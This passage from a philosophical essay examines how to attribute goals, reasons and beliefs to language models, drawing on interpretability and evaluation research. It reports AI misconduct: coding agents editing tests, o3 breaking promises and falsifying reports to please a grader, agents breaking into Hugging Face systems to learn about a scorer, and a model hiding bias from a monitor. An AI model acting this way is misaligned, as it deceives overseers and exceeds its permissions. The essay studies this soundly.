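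Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine two mice that smell the same cheese and move at the same moment. If they are competing, what each should do depends on what the other will do. If one mouse walks away, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell, and the other can't choose sensibly without knowing which. MacDermott and colleagues' measure treats everything outside the system as an environment that responds in a fixed way, so it works only if the other mouse's habits are fixed. Kenton and colleagues allow for several agents that adapt to one another. But Rajcic and Søgaard point out that methods from game theory require further assumptions about matters such as whether the mice are cooperating, and that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The objection shows that goal-directedness is hard to measure among interacting agents, which is how many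 artificial agents now work, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure.

They conclude that a score measures only how well a system fits the model used to describe it. This is true in the sense that we can't say how goal-directed a system is without specifying a goal and the outcomes we are considering. But once we have specified them, two observers with the same record of the mouse's moves will calculate the same score. Speed also depends on what we measure it against, but we don't usually consider it subjective. Dennett likewise held that the success of the intentional stance is an objective matter.

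Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to run simulations in which many agents interact, and to watch for features such as persistence without first deciding what any agent wants. This could well reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to test for. But an agent that tries different methods is persistent only if they are all ways of reaching the same result, so anyone looking for persistence needs some idea of what the agent is trying to achieve.

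## Telling the reason a model acted on from the reasons it could have had

Even if we agree that the coding agent that changed its tests was pursuing a goal, we still face Davidson's challenge of saying which reason it acted on. It may have taken the programmer's instruction too literally, believed that the expected answers were wrong, or wanted a high score from whatever automatic check would assess its work.

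To decide what to do next, the programmer needs to know which reason the agent acted on. Clearer instructions should help if the agent misunderstood her, but an agent pursuing only a high score may follow them only where it expects a check.

### What models write about their reasons

The easiest thing for the programmer to do is to read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write before they act or answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it mentions what actually influenced the answer. They often test it with hints:

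1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, but add a hint that points to a particular option. For example, the prompt may include a professor's opinion, or data about the question that happens to contain an answer.
3. If the model switches to the option in the hint, they infer that the hint changed its answer.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

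*Lie to Me* (Young 2026) describes two earlier studies of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The cues changed the models' answers to reasoning problems, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than the reasoning that mentioned it.

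Those two models are now old, but Young ran the test on 12 more recent or openly available ones, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers trained a model than on its size. Models mentioned a hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, by a count of keywords, but in their final answers only about 28.6% of the time. A programmer who reads only the agent's closing report may therefore miss a reason that the agent wrote down earlier.

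These percentages are rough. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. We therefore can't conclude that something had no influence just because a model doesn't mention it.

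Training can make this worse. Chen and colleagues rewarded models for answers they could get by exploiting a hint. The models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. The programmer's situation is similar, since she worries that training rewarded her agent for passing tests by any means.

Another kind of experiment alters the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning early or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the written steps are not why the model gave it. The effect varied a lot between tasks, so the programmer can't assume that reasoning which guides an agent in one kind of work also guides it in another.

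### People's reports of their own reasons

People can also be wrong about their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes one of their studies, in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it could have influenced them.

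Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people often explain their behaviour from common ideas about what usually influences such behaviour. As evidence, they noted that observers who had only heard a situation described often gave the same explanations as people who had been in it. If they are right, someone explaining why she chose a pair of stockings may be in much the same position as Anscombe's detective, who knows what the shopper is doing only by watching him.

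Nisbett and Wilson's study shows that people overlook causes of their choices, which is not quite the same as being wrong about the reasons they acted on. The position of the stockings may affect which pair a shopper chooses, but it is not her reason for choosing it. She may have chosen the pair on the right because its knit seemed finer, and it may have seemed finer because she looked at it last. She would then be right about her reason and unaware only of what caused her to have it.

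Some hints, however, give a language model a good reason for its answer, at least if it is trying to be marked correct. For example, the data accompanying a question may contain the answer. A model that relies on the data and then writes an independent argument for the same answer has left out the reason it acted on. But a switch to the hinted answer doesn't by itself show that the model used the data as evidence. Seeing "C" in the data may simply have made "C" a more probable output, as the position of the stockings made one pair more popular.

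### Probing and intervention

Researchers can also examine the network's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce as it processes text. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, explain how researchers study them with a probe, which is a small, separate classifier. To find out whether a model distinguishes true sentences from false ones, researchers give the probe the activations for "China is bigger than the Vatican" with the label "true", those for "Russia is smaller than Hungary" with the label "false", and many more examples. If the probe can then label new sentences correctly from their activations alone, the activations contain information that distinguishes true sentences from false ones.

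*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) used probes to predict whether a model would rely on a hint. Probes applied before the model began its reasoning did as well as a second language model that read all of the reasoning, and probes applied afterwards did better. A model's use of a hint therefore often seems to be largely settled before it writes any reasoning.

But a successful prediction does not identify a cause. For example, the probe might be detecting that the question is hard for the model, and models may rely more on hints when questions are hard.

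Rajcic and Søgaard raise a further problem for probes for goals, such as the classifiers Xu and Rivera trained to recognise goal-directedness from a network's activations. They object that neither looking inside a system nor watching its behaviour tells us how finely to describe its goal. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it in under an hour, and a probe trained only on examples of players winning quickly could not tell these goals apart. This seems right, but researchers can reduce the problem by including examples in which one goal is achieved and the other is not. To separate the goal of passing tests from the goal of pleasing a scorer, they would need cases in which the scorer ignores the tests.

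To find out whether a state inside the network affects what the model does, researchers have to change that state and see what happens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, also an old model now. Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it write a second line that rhymed. They found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". They had expected the model to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, since it produces one word at a time. When they suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the line ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green" instead, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

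Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, used simpler methods to find similar effects in many models. By changing the activations at the end of the first line, they could change both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* more cautiously counts a model as planning only if one representation helps to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models passed this test in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" was coming next. With rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even large models seldom planned far ahead.

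The same paper found that inserting a representation of a word can cause a model to plan for that word, so an insertion experiment may create the plan it was meant to detect. Suppressing a representation that is already there, as Anthropic's researchers did with "rabbit", gives better evidence of what the model was doing before the intervention.

### How a model adds

Anthropic also studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. But when researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. Anthropic thinks the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of calculating. Nisbett and Wilson suggested something similar about people.

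The finding is less relevant to operative reasons than it first appears. If someone asks why I wrote 95, I can say that I was adding 36 and 59, and this is true even if I know nothing about how my brain added them. The model was wrong about its method, but it could still have been right about what it was trying to do.

In the same work, researchers gave the model a difficult calculation and a hint about the answer. The model sometimes worked backwards from the suggested answer, looking for steps that would lead to it. Its written steps looked like its reason for the answer, although it had chosen them because they led to the answer in the hint. An honest calculation could have contained the same steps, so the researchers could identify the model's actual reason only from the order of events inside the network.

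These methods are still limited. Anthropic reported in 2025 that even for a short prompt, the methods captured only a fraction of the network's computation, and a person needed several hours to understand the result. A coding agent's session can be many thousands of times longer than such a prompt.

### Whether a planned rhyme is both a reason and a cause

Davidson thought that a reason must both make sense of an action and cause it. The representation of "rabbit" seems to do both. It makes sense of the words that come before the rhyme, since a line about hunger is a good way to get from a carrot to a rabbit. The interventions suggest that it also helped to produce them. A word that the model has not yet written can affect the words before it because its representation is already present when the model writes them. Hempel and Oppenheim dealt with future goals in the same way.

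The words also seem to depend on the representation in the right way. The climber's wish to be rid of the other man made his hands shake but did not guide them. When researchers replace "rabbit" with "green", however, the model writes a different line that leads up to "green". Alston's man makes the same kind of adjustment when the refrigerator door sticks.

Still, the representation is at most part of a reason in Davidson's sense, which consists of a pro attitude and a belief. It may explain why the model wrote about hunger, but not why it was aiming for "rabbit", which was presumably to complete the rhyme. The model also wrote a line towards "green", which did not rhyme, so it can write towards a word without doing so to complete a rhyme. To show that it chose "rabbit" for the rhyme, researchers would also have to find what represents the need to rhyme, alter it, and see whether the planned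 word changed.

Friedman and Duede discuss a paper in which Williams asks whether representations like this are intentions. Williams applies Bratman's account and finds that they meet several of its conditions. They direct what the model writes, they can concern words at least ten places ahead, and their content can be abstract. But they don't seem to commit the model as an intention commits a person. After the model has settled on one word, other candidates continue to influence the line, so it often still suits them too. Williams concludes that if these representations are intentions, they are not so in the same sense as ours.

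Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep their alternatives open. Bratman's man, for instance, might choose a route to one of his two bookshops that passes the other in case the first is closed, while still intending to go to the first. So the influence of other rhymes could be a sign of weak commitment or of sensible planning, and we can't tell which from a single couplet.

### Testing inner states against behaviour

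This is an example of Friedman and Duede's general argument. A probe or an intervention can show that a state exists and has effects, but several psychological descriptions may fit that state equally well. To choose between them, we have to see how the system behaves across many situations.

The main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on without necessarily believing it. A lawyer may accept, for the purposes of the trial, that her client is innocent. Belief should depend on the evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. If a probe finds a state corresponding to "true", we can't tell from that whether the model believes the sentence or merely accepts it. We would have to change the evidence and the stakes separately and see which affects what the model does.

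They also borrow a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by producing an electric field, and researchers first studied how the fish react to signals that affect the whole body. The researchers realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals come mostly from other fish, while signals from prey affect a much smaller area. When they tested these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed. They needed to know what the fish were doing to know what to look for inside them.

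Friedman and Duede seem right that we can't identify a reason from an inner state alone. Suppose researchers find a state in the coding agent that is active whenever it works on getting tests to pass. They wouldn't know whether to call it a desire to pass tests or a desire to please a scorer until they saw what the agent does when passing the tests wouldn't improve its score.

But behaviour may not be enough either. Like the poisoner, an agent with a second motive in reserve may behave the same way whichever motive it acts on, so researchers would also need to examine the agent's internal workings.

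### Changing what a model believes

Sehon's counterfactual questions suggest a further method: changing an agent's beliefs to see whether its behaviour changes as a particular goal would require. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used this method to separate two goals that normally lead to the same actions: doing what users or developers want, and doing what the grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's outputs. As long as it rewards what people want, a model with either goal behaves in the same way.

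The prompt could have included a statement that the grader and the users want different things. But a model might disbelieve this or recognise it as a test, and some models in the study did. One wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Its action favoured the users, but by its own account it was trying to please the grader.

Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the belief into the model. For each claim, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and company memos, from an imaginary world in which the claim was true, then briefly trained the model on them. The documents described what the grader or the developers preferred, but never how an AI system behaved, because the model might simply have copied that behaviour.

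They could not change beliefs about the grader alone. If a model learns that the grader prefers a certain style of code, it may conclude that users like that style too, and adopt it to please them. So they made two versions of each model with opposite beliefs. In one version the grader prefers option f and the developers prefer the alternative, and in the other it is the reverse. They then compared how often each version chose f:

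gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and the developers don't) − (rate of f when the developers prefer f and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader, and a negative gap means it tends to side with the developers. Most of the choices were matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither option was better in itself.

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It usually identified whom a model had been trained to please. On short programming tasks, the model trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the users by 81 percentage points. The model trained to please users was an exception, since it leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks. They think its training had not fully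 overcome an earlier leaning towards the grader.

They then tested four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Later copies sided with the grader more than earlier ones, on average over 14 sets of coding tasks. Their behavior changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and developers.

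A further experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. This table shows how often it broke its promise:

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
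| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy usually did what it believed the grader rewarded, whether that meant breaking the promise or keeping it. If we had seen only the version that kept its promise 91% of the time, we might have thought it valued honesty. The results were similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

Models that had learned to cheat were also more sensitive to the grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing tests without checking how they passed, and both learned to edit the test files. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

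This is the most direct evidence so far about why a model like the coding agent edits its tests, but it is limited. The tasks were mostly short and simple, and the trend during training comes from a single run. A small gap is hard to interpret because the model may have failed to recall the documents during the task. Training on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. We also cannot tell from the results whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself.

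Davidson's poisoner also illustrates a limit of the experiment, which shows only which side a model takes when the grader and the developers disagree. When they agree, a model that would side with the grader in a conflict could still be acting on what the developers want. And because the gap describes a tendency over many runs, it doesn't show why the model did something on one occasion.

What a model writes can help identify the reason it acted on in a single run. In one run, the late copy of o3 wrote that its work was usually graded on whether the tests passed, and that it would therefore make the promise and break it. The experiment had already shown that beliefs about the grader change what this model does, so we have more reason to trust its explanation than if we had only the text. If the model hadn't mentioned grading, we could have concluded little from that. Højmark and colleagues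 report that Anthropic found signs of awareness of a grader in the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

### Attributing a motive after an incident

Investigators of a real incident usually can't run a controlled experiment. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) asked, among other things, why so many agents had joined in. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is at Redwood Research.

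The evidence was mainly what the agents had written in their reasoning and in messages to one another. AI systems read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and labeled every motive each agent had expressed. They labeled 97 of the records with learning about or gaining access to the program that scored the evaluation, and 89 with finding solutions or records of other attempts. Less common motives included gaining access to shared resources (66) and helping other agents (21).

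At least 86 of the 100 agents must therefore have expressed both of the two most common motives, so we can't tell from these counts which one an agent acted on. When an AI system tried to identify each agent's main motive, it chose interest in the scorer for about 60% and interest in solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues also note that many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, which would have given them little reason to look for a legitimate solution. But the researchers found the two motives hard to separate, since an agent could want other agents' records for reasons unrelated to finding a solution.

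Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and the AI system that helped them often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The attribution also depends on the agents' written reasoning, which may have left out what led them to act. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model, so they could not test whether new copies of it would still join if they believed, for example, that the scorer would not look at how they had obtained their answers.

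## Whether language models have beliefs and desires

If an AI agent broke into a system because it wanted to find out how the scorer worked, then it had a desire to find this out and a belief that breaking in would help. Philosophers disagree about what would make this literally true. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett think it is enough that attributing beliefs and desires to the agent explains its behaviour well. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor also require the agent to have inner states that carry the content of those beliefs and desires and cause the behaviour.

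In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) apply both views to language models. They conclude that models represent the world, but that we don't yet know whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. Both views require such dispositions, because a belief has to combine with desires to guide what someone does.

### Representing a game board

Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that different philosophers have placed on mental representation:

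- The state carries information about what it represents.
- It affects what the system does.
- It takes part in something like ordinary reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents.
- A selection process, such as evolution, gave it the job of carrying this information.

Their main example is a small network that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without describing the rules or the board. The network learned to produce mostly legal moves. Probes given only its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

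The probes themselves might have computed the board from a record of the moves, so the researchers also altered the activations. When they changed the state that seemed to represent a square, the network produced moves that would be legal on the altered board. Othello has four possible opening moves, and a network trained only on games with three of these openings played equally well after the fourth, so it had not just memorised games.

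This is good evidence for the first two conditions, but the third is less certain. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report later work suggesting that the network relies on many local, sometimes conflicting rules, and they find no evidence that it plays out future moves to plan a win. Othello is also a closed world with a few exact rules, so the network shows what this kind of system can learn but doesn't establish what a commercial language model has learned about Paris or marriage.

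Ordinary language models provide some evidence about structure. Researchers gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, examples that matched names of reddish colours with the numbers computers use to specify them. It could then give roughly the right numbers for blues. It seems to have learned from text how colours are related, and needed only a few examples to connect these relations to the numbers. On the condition about selection, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that training keeps the weights that reduce errors, much as evolution keeps useful traits. Unlike genetic mutations, the changes training makes to weights are not random, but they see no reason why that should matter.

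A representation of a fact may still not be a belief. Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein proposed, according to Millière and Buckner, that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, work the same way across topics and guide what the model writes. Current methods have not found states that clearly do all this. In one test, probes that could separate true sentences from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same sentences. Such a probe may label both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. It has probably learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth, such as being the kind of sentence that appears in Wikipedia.

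### The "stochastic parrot" objection

In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots". On this view, a model trained only to predict the next word reproduces statistical patterns in text and represents nothing beyond that text.

Goldstein and Levinstein give four replies. First, people also learn a great deal from statistical patterns. Second, representing the world can help a system predict text. For example, a system that represents some physics can more easily continue a physics textbook. Third, models can do things that nobody specifically trained them to do, such as picking up a new task from a few examples. Fourth, researchers have found structured representations inside models. The third reply is the weakest, because the training text may contain many similar tasks. The second and fourth support each other, because the second explains why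 training would produce the kind of representations described in the fourth.

A network trained to predict the answers to sums can learn to add. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained one on sums that work like hours on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. At first it got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it could do new sums too. It had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add by moving round it, and it then lost the parts that stored memorised answers.

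Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, find a fallacy in the claim that a model is "just autocomplete". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that he is only that. Likewise, the fact that a model predicts text doesn't show that it does nothing else. A sceptic would have to show that predicting text leaves nothing for beliefs to explain. Describing how the model works isn't enough to show this.

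A related objection is that a model trained on text has no contact with what the text is about. Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands. It learns to imitate the islanders' small talk. But it has never seen a tree, and it doesn't understand when one of them describes a catapult she has invented. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that the octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They leave open whether it would succeed in representing the catapult. Many models now also process images, so the objection doesn't apply to them in this form.

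### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever don't think we need to look inside a model at all. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Their argument, which Millière and Buckner summarise, runs roughly as follows:

1. We can observe that ChatGPT answers questions, just as we observe that people do.
2. Answering a question requires beliefs and intentions.
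3. So ChatGPT has beliefs and intentions.

They deny that we are only speaking loosely or pretending when we say that a language model answers a question. They also don't think its strange mistakes show that it has no mind. Children invent facts and walk away in the middle of conversations, but they have minds. Aliens with perfect memories would be wrong to conclude that we have no minds just because we can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

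The first two steps support each other only if we already trust the observation. Someone who doubts that ChatGPT has intentions can accept the second step and conclude that it doesn't really answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, similarly argue that a model's words have literal meaning only if the model has certain intentions, and that it can't plausibly have them. Such ordinary observations can also mislead us, since people readily confided in Weizenbaum's two-hundred-line program that imitated a psychiatrist. Cappelen and Dever are right that we should take what models seem to do as evidence, but we need some way of checking that evidence.

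### Libraries and new names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik instead compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend this view, then present a problem for it.

Lederman and Mahowald use a simple program to explain how sentences that a language model writes for the first time can get their meaning from existing text. The program swaps the names in a sentence, so it might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. The new sentence gets its form from the original, and the name gets its meaning from earlier uses of it. Language models do something similar on a larger scale. They produce intelligible text because people trained them on intelligible text, and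 would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. By contrast, the same sentence would mean nothing if the wind happened to blow sand into its shape.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have got this reference from the training text if nobody there had used it for him. In a second case, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist before the model drew them.

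Perhaps people's intentions give the new names their reference in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four possibilities:

| Whose intentions | Problem |
|---|---|
| People who rate outputs in training | Models without this training would probably use new names just as well |
| The model's creators | One team might build a model for conversation and another build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
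| Whoever wrote the prompt | A program could produce the same prompt at random |
| The reader | Readers could also learn from a frog whose croak sounded like "rain" and came only before rain, but the croak would not be a word |

They find the last of these the most promising. But there is no problem if the model itself has intentions, because it can then name Robespierre as a person would, by intending to use the name for him. They take this as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

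The evidence seems weak, because a reader can work out that Robespierre fits the description whether or not "Marion Starlight" refers to him, much as we can solve a crossword clue. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for a defender of the library view who denies that the new names refer, though denying this means giving up a natural reading of the text.

Their account of when beliefs explain behaviour well gives them a better argument. The explanation should make accurate predictions, apply to many situations and be easy to use. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, we can predict that it will describe Lu as someone who teaches, holds office hours and reads French. If it adds, without evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. We could calculate all this from the network's weights in principle, but not in practice.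 If the model gave wildly inconsistent answers about Lu, we would stop ascribing beliefs about Lu to it, and if it did so on every subject, we would stop ascribing beliefs to it at all.

### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, agrees about beliefs but not about desires. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it correctly said Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where his bride was, and where Sally should go to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married. The answers were consistent with one another, and we could have predicted them by supposing that the model believed Balzac was married in Berdychiv and knew what a wedding is. In another trial it said Paris, so the belief was not entirely secure.

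Dennett's method is to ascribe the desires that a system ought to have, given its needs. Frankish thinks that people want to inform, warn or comfort one another because they are social animals who depend on one another, whereas a language model has no needs that talking to us could satisfy. He therefore ascribes to it a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game. In this game, the player receives text from an unknown source and must reply as a cooperative speaker would, with answers that are informative, true, relevant and clear. On this view, ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believed this was a good move in the game, and it did not inform Frankish of anything, though he may have learned something from it.

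Frankish compares this with a chess computer, which has no use for winning but whose moves we can predict by supposing that it wants to play chess. The comparison suggests an objection, because if training can give a system a desire to play a game that does it no good, it could presumably also give it a desire to inform people. Frankish's better reason is that we need only the one desire to predict everything a chatbot writes. He would not say the same of people, because we need many more desires to make sense of what they do besides talking.

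By the same reasoning, a language model that acts through tools may have more desires than a chatbot. We can't predict from the rules of polite conversation whether the coding agent will repair the program or change the expected answers, so we have to ascribe some further goal to it. Frankish's account fits the chatbots he was writing about better than it fits present-day agents.

### Whether the behaviour is stable enough

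Goldstein and Levinstein discuss two kinds of evidence that models have dispositions to act. The first comes from games. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a way to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. In a study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, the earlier of two ChatGPT models tended to offer more as the proposer if it had already been the responder. The later model's offers did not change, but it tended to ask for less as the responder if it had already been the proposer. The models seem to have taken account of the other player's position. But the earlier rounds were also part of the text they were reading, and any change in that text can affect what a model does.

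The second kind of evidence comes from agents. Coding agents can divide a large task into smaller ones, write and test code across many files, and change their approach when something fails. It is natural to explain this by what the agent believes about the code and what it wants to achieve. Goldstein and Levinstein mention several complications, including that the user supplies the goal and that agents often begin each session with no memory of the last. They worry more about instability. A small change in a prompt's wording can make a model behave very differently, which makes it hard to see the model as using various means to reach one goal.

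They suggest two replies. One is that each session produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent that wants to beat you at chess on Tuesday need not have anything in common with the one that wrote you a poem on Monday. This is plausible when the tasks differ. But it doesn't help if changing one word in a question would have reversed the model's answer, because we still couldn't say what Tuesday's agent believes.

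The other reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the changing behaviour. The model may write different things to different people because it does not always write what it believes. This could be true, but we would need to say in advance what would please each user. If we decide only after reading the answer, we are choosing a desire to fit behaviour we already know about, as Dennett did with the lectern.

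Researchers have also looked for stable preferences. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models had more coherent preferences, meaning that their choices between outcomes came closer to fitting a single ranking. For example, if a model's preferences are coherent and it prefers A to B and B to C, it will also prefer A to C. Other studies have found that models' preferences shift with the wording of the question.

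These findings are compatible. Suppose a model ranks a school above a library and a library above a museum when asked which building it would "save", but reverses the order when asked which it would "protect". Its choices are coherent under each wording, but we can't say which building it cares about most. Averaging can also hide the effect of how a question is presented. If a model always picks the first option and we ask every question in both orders, it will pick each option half the time. It will look indifferent when it is actually responding to position, like the shoppers who chose the stockings on the right. So coherence alone doesn't establish that a model wants anything. The evidence would be stronger if a model's stated preferences also predicted its choices between the same outcomes during a task.

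Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalism is easier for models to satisfy than interpretationism, even though interpretationism has weaker requirements, because researchers can inspect everything inside a network but still have much less evidence about its behaviour than about people's. But instability is a problem for representationalists, because if an inner state guides what a model does under one wording but not another, it is doubtful that the state is a belief.

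### Belief as a matter of degree

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) compares three views of language models. On the first, they are mindless machines, and it is wrong to ascribe mental states to them. On the second, they are mere role-players, and we can talk about their beliefs as we talk about those of a character in a novel. Shevlin doubts that this view is stable, because a character's behaviour normally makes sense thanks to an actor or author with real beliefs and intentions. On the third view, which he finds more promising, they are minimal cognitive agents, with something like beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else.

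He defends this by arguing that some mental states depend more on a particular mechanism than others do. Some people who report that they can't form mental images can still work out how an object would look if rotated. We say that they do this without a mental image, not that they have an unusual kind of mental image, so having one must involve more than being able to do the task. Nausea and pain also seem to depend on particular mechanisms, and a language model is unlikely to have them. Belief seems to depend much less on mechanism. If we met aliens with a complex civilisation but no emotions or sensations like ours, we would still have to ascribe beliefs and desires to them to understand what they were doing.

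Some representationalists would disagree. On one account that Shevlin describes, part of what makes a state a belief is that evidence against it makes the believer uncomfortable, which is probably not true of any state in a language model. Shevlin replies that this may be a good theory of human belief but too narrow a theory of belief in general. Flies can see, even though the light-sensitive cells in their eyes work differently from those in ours.

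He also suggests asking how a state resembles an ordinary belief and how it differs, rather than whether it is one. Someone with Capgras delusion is convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but may not wonder who did it or why. He holds this conviction as firmly as an ordinary belief, but it affects the rest of his thinking much less. A chess computer's "beliefs" are only about the game. A language model's states may respond well to evidence and combine with one another across many subjects, but they may also last only as long as a conversation and involve no feeling.

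This seems a sensible way to describe the evidence, and we can also use it to decide what to check before relying on a claim about what a model believes or wants. If the coding agent writes that the expected answers are wrong, we should check whether it would change its mind on seeing the specification, and whether it would write new tests differently. If it would do neither, it may be misleading to say that it believes the answers are wrong, even if it writes this every time we ask.

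### Why a dog is easier to understand

A model may have beliefs and desires even though it is very hard to discover what they are. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why they are harder to discover in models than in animals. Like Dennett, they hold that we can often work out one of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions from the other two.

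We can see what a dog does and have a fair idea of what it wants, because animals mostly want to eat, mate, fight or escape. If a hungry dog goes straight to one of two covered bowls, it probably believes the food is there. But a dog's beliefs can be hard to establish. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door open. If it keeps whining when its owner plainly doesn't believe it needs the toilet, the second explanation is more likely.

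We don't know what a language model wants either. Reducing its errors in training may explain how it came to have any desires it has without being one of them, just as spreading its genes may explain a dog's desires without being something the dog wants. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers rewarded for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language. It may have been trying to hide its bias from the monitor, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain people. We can't decide between these explanations by starting from a desire we already know the model has, as the dog's owner can with the dog.

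A model's beliefs also change with its context more easily than an animal's do. If we tell a model that it works for a bank, it may come to believe this, or it may take the statement as a request to play a part. This makes it hard to find out what a model would do if it believed something else, because we can't be sure that our prompt has changed only the belief.

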